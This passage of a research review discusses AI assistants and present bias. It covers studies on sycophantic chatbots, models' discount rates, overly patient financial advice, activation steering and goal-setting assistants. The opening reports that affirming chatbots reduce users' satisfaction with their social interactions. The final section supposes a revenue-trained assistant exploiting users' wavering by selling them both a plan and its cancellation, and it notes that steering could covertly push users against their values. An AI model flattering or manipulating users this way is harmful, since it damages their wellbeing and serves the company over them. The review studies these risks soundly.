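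*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, using chatbots that readily affirmed what users said. In the three-week study, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from such a chatbot as from close friends and family, and reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Yet when people could choose between response styles, most chose the affirming one, because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Training on those choices would reward the style that made users less satisfied with their social interactions.

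Three weeks is still short, and the choice alone doesn't establish present bias. People may not foresee the effect on their friendships, or may foresee it and still think the comfort worthwhile. To show that the timing of feedback is to blame, researchers would have to train one version of a chatbot on early judgements and another on late ones, then follow their users for months. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to particular behaviours of a model, and that training is only one of several causes. They don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for people, which they recognise would raise questions of paternalism.

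So the case for measuring long-term effects is strong, while the case that immediate feedback has already caused widespread harm is not yet established.

### How patient are the models?

Advising someone about saving, studying or exercise means weighing a sacrifice now against a benefit later, so a model that gives such advice implicitly applies some discount function, even if nobody chose it.

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models what sum in one year, and what sum in ten years, would be as good as $100 today. The models' median answers were $105 and $259. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, these imply a δ of about 0.90 a year and a β of about 1.05. Pooling the models with survey respondents from 53 countries gives medians of $200 and $1,000, which imply a δ of 0.84 and a β of 0.60. But $259 is also what $100 becomes after ten years at 10 per cent interest,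 so some models may have been calculating a return. Erdem and Ashok also report a δ above 1 for four models. This seems inconsistent with their own figures, because every model's typical ten-year sum was larger than any model's one-year sum, which gives a δ below 1 under their formula.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people on a standard questionnaire. This patience was fragile, since asking for step-by-step reasoning made a small model more present-biased and a somewhat larger one more patient.

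They also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, so the errors of small models are a poor guide to the systems most people use.

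Instructions don't always shift a model's time preferences as intended. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, then offered them small sums at different dates. Only two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, changed their choices substantially as instructed. These two also became more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient when imagining a disaster. None of the 12 changed its choices based on whether the person lived in Iran, the United States or Europe, though it isn't clear that a good adviser should infer someone's patience from their country. All 12 models are now old. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a related problem in several models that researchers had steered towards sadness, which did not consistently wait more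 often as the return on waiting rose.

### Advice that saves too much

A model's choices for itself may differ from the advice it gives. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for help with spending, saving and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of people who followed its advice every year. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less.

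But the advice was too patient. A standard economic model reproduced it only with an annual discount factor of 1.034, which gives a benefit 30 years away about 2.7 times the weight of the same benefit today. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. In over 98 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 also told retired people to withdraw at most 4 per cent of their savings a year. It told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had savings to draw on.

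Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of paternalism, since people who save less than they are told to may end up closer to the right amount if the target is too high. That could help a present-biased user, but someone who follows the advice exactly will give up too much while young and may leave much of the money unspent. Even a long-run self that gives the present no extra weight would not want it to count for less than the distant future. With a structured request that set out the person's finances and mentioned lifetime planning, the estimated discount factor fell to 0.990, which lowers the weight on a benefit 30 years away from 2.7 to 0.74. How a user words the question can therefore matter more than which of these models they ask.

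The same risk applies to study and health. An assistant that discounts future benefits too little may recommend punishing revision schedules or exercise plans, and one that discounts them too much may advise against physiotherapy whose benefits would outweigh the effort within a year.

### Steering a model's time horizon

Two experiments in 2026 changed models' patience by altering their internal activations. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave Qwen3-32B questions that each had a short-term and a long-term answer. They averaged the model's activations for each kind of answer and subtracted the short-term average from the long-term one. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space. Adding a multiple of it while the model writes pushes the model towards long-term answers, and subtracting it has the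 opposite effect.

They then asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or a larger one later. They had not used this kind of question to find the direction. On average, the unsteered model advised waiting if the later sum was at least 2.7 times as large. Steering towards the short term in one layer of the network raised this threshold to 8.3, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. Random directions of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects.

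The pattern across delays suggests that steering changed something besides present bias. If it had changed only β, it would have multiplied the required sum by the same factor at every delay. Instead, the sums required under the two kinds of steering differed by a factor of about five at the median delay and more than 56 at ten years. This resembles a change in long-run patience, which would be the wrong correction for a user whose only problem is present bias.

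Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced time preference in Qwen3-4B mainly to its middle and upper layers. Steering there raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold, but a slightly stronger push made the text worse. Steering worked best at different layers from the one where the researchers could read the preference most accurately, so finding where a preference is easiest to read doesn't show where to intervene.

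Steering isn't yet precise. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so steering may change those qualities too. Mráz and Shenk didn't test whether a simple instruction would work as well. They also warn that someone could use the method to push users towards decisions that go against their values, and a user would struggle to notice a change made inside the model.

### Assistants that remember goals

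An assistant with a memory could store what a person planned on day 0 and why, then bring up the plan on day 1. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants from practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and their values. A record of requests alone would mostly capture immediate wants.

Early trials suggest that this can help, and that it matters who writes the goals. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, a written questionnaire or no support. Two weeks later, the coached group reported more progress than the group with no support (3.45 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale). The questionnaire group scored 3.34, not significantly less than the coached group. The coach did clearly add a feeling of having to answer to someone, which works like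 a soft commitment device.

Help with wording seems to do less. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), a trial with 543 people, guidance and feedback from a chatbot led to better goals and plans but didn't increase people's commitment or their intention to act. Letting the AI write the goals may even make people less likely to act on them. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) followed up 332 people after two weeks and found that 73 per cent of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of their three goals, compared with 47 per cent of those whose goals an AI wrote. People who wrote their own goals also remembered them better, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

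An assistant should therefore ask people for their goals and keep the wording they use. But these trials relied on self-reported progress over two weeks and didn't test whether a reminder helps when someone is about to abandon a plan, which is the question that matters most for present bias.

### Loyalty and exploitation

An assistant that knows a person's goals can also predict when they will waver. Suppose a naive person with a β of 0.7 needs the assistant to sign them up for the running task. On day 0 they would pay up to 1.4 units for this, because they expect to do the task. On day 1 they would pay up to 0.4 units to get out of it. A company could charge them almost 1.8 units in total, and they would not have done the task.

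Benthall and Shekman (2023) point out in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that a system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can learn to obtain users' uninformed consent without any designer intending it. A system trained on revenue could similarly learn to sell a user an ambitious plan on Sunday and then sell the same user a cancellation on Monday.

Benthall and Shekman propose designing some AI systems as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a doctor, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. They argue for this because users can't negotiate terms for every situation and rarely read the ones they accept. A designer would first define what the system is for and whom it serves, then assess those people's best interests and build the system to pursue them. For personal assistants, the duties under discussion include avoiding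 conflicts of interest, disclosing potential ones, making the system's objective transparent and asking for the user's input when needed. The law on this is unsettled, and Benthall and Shekman take no position on which systems it should cover.

A duty to serve someone's best interests doesn't settle whether their plan or their present wish should prevail. Trust law partly addresses similar conflicts between beneficiaries. Trustees may give beneficiaries' interests different weights, but not out of self-interest. Applied to a person's selves at different times, this duty of impartiality would let an assistant side with either the plan or the present wish, but not because it earns the company more. An auditor could test for this by comparing how often the assistant supports users' plans when doing so makes the company money and when it loses the company money.
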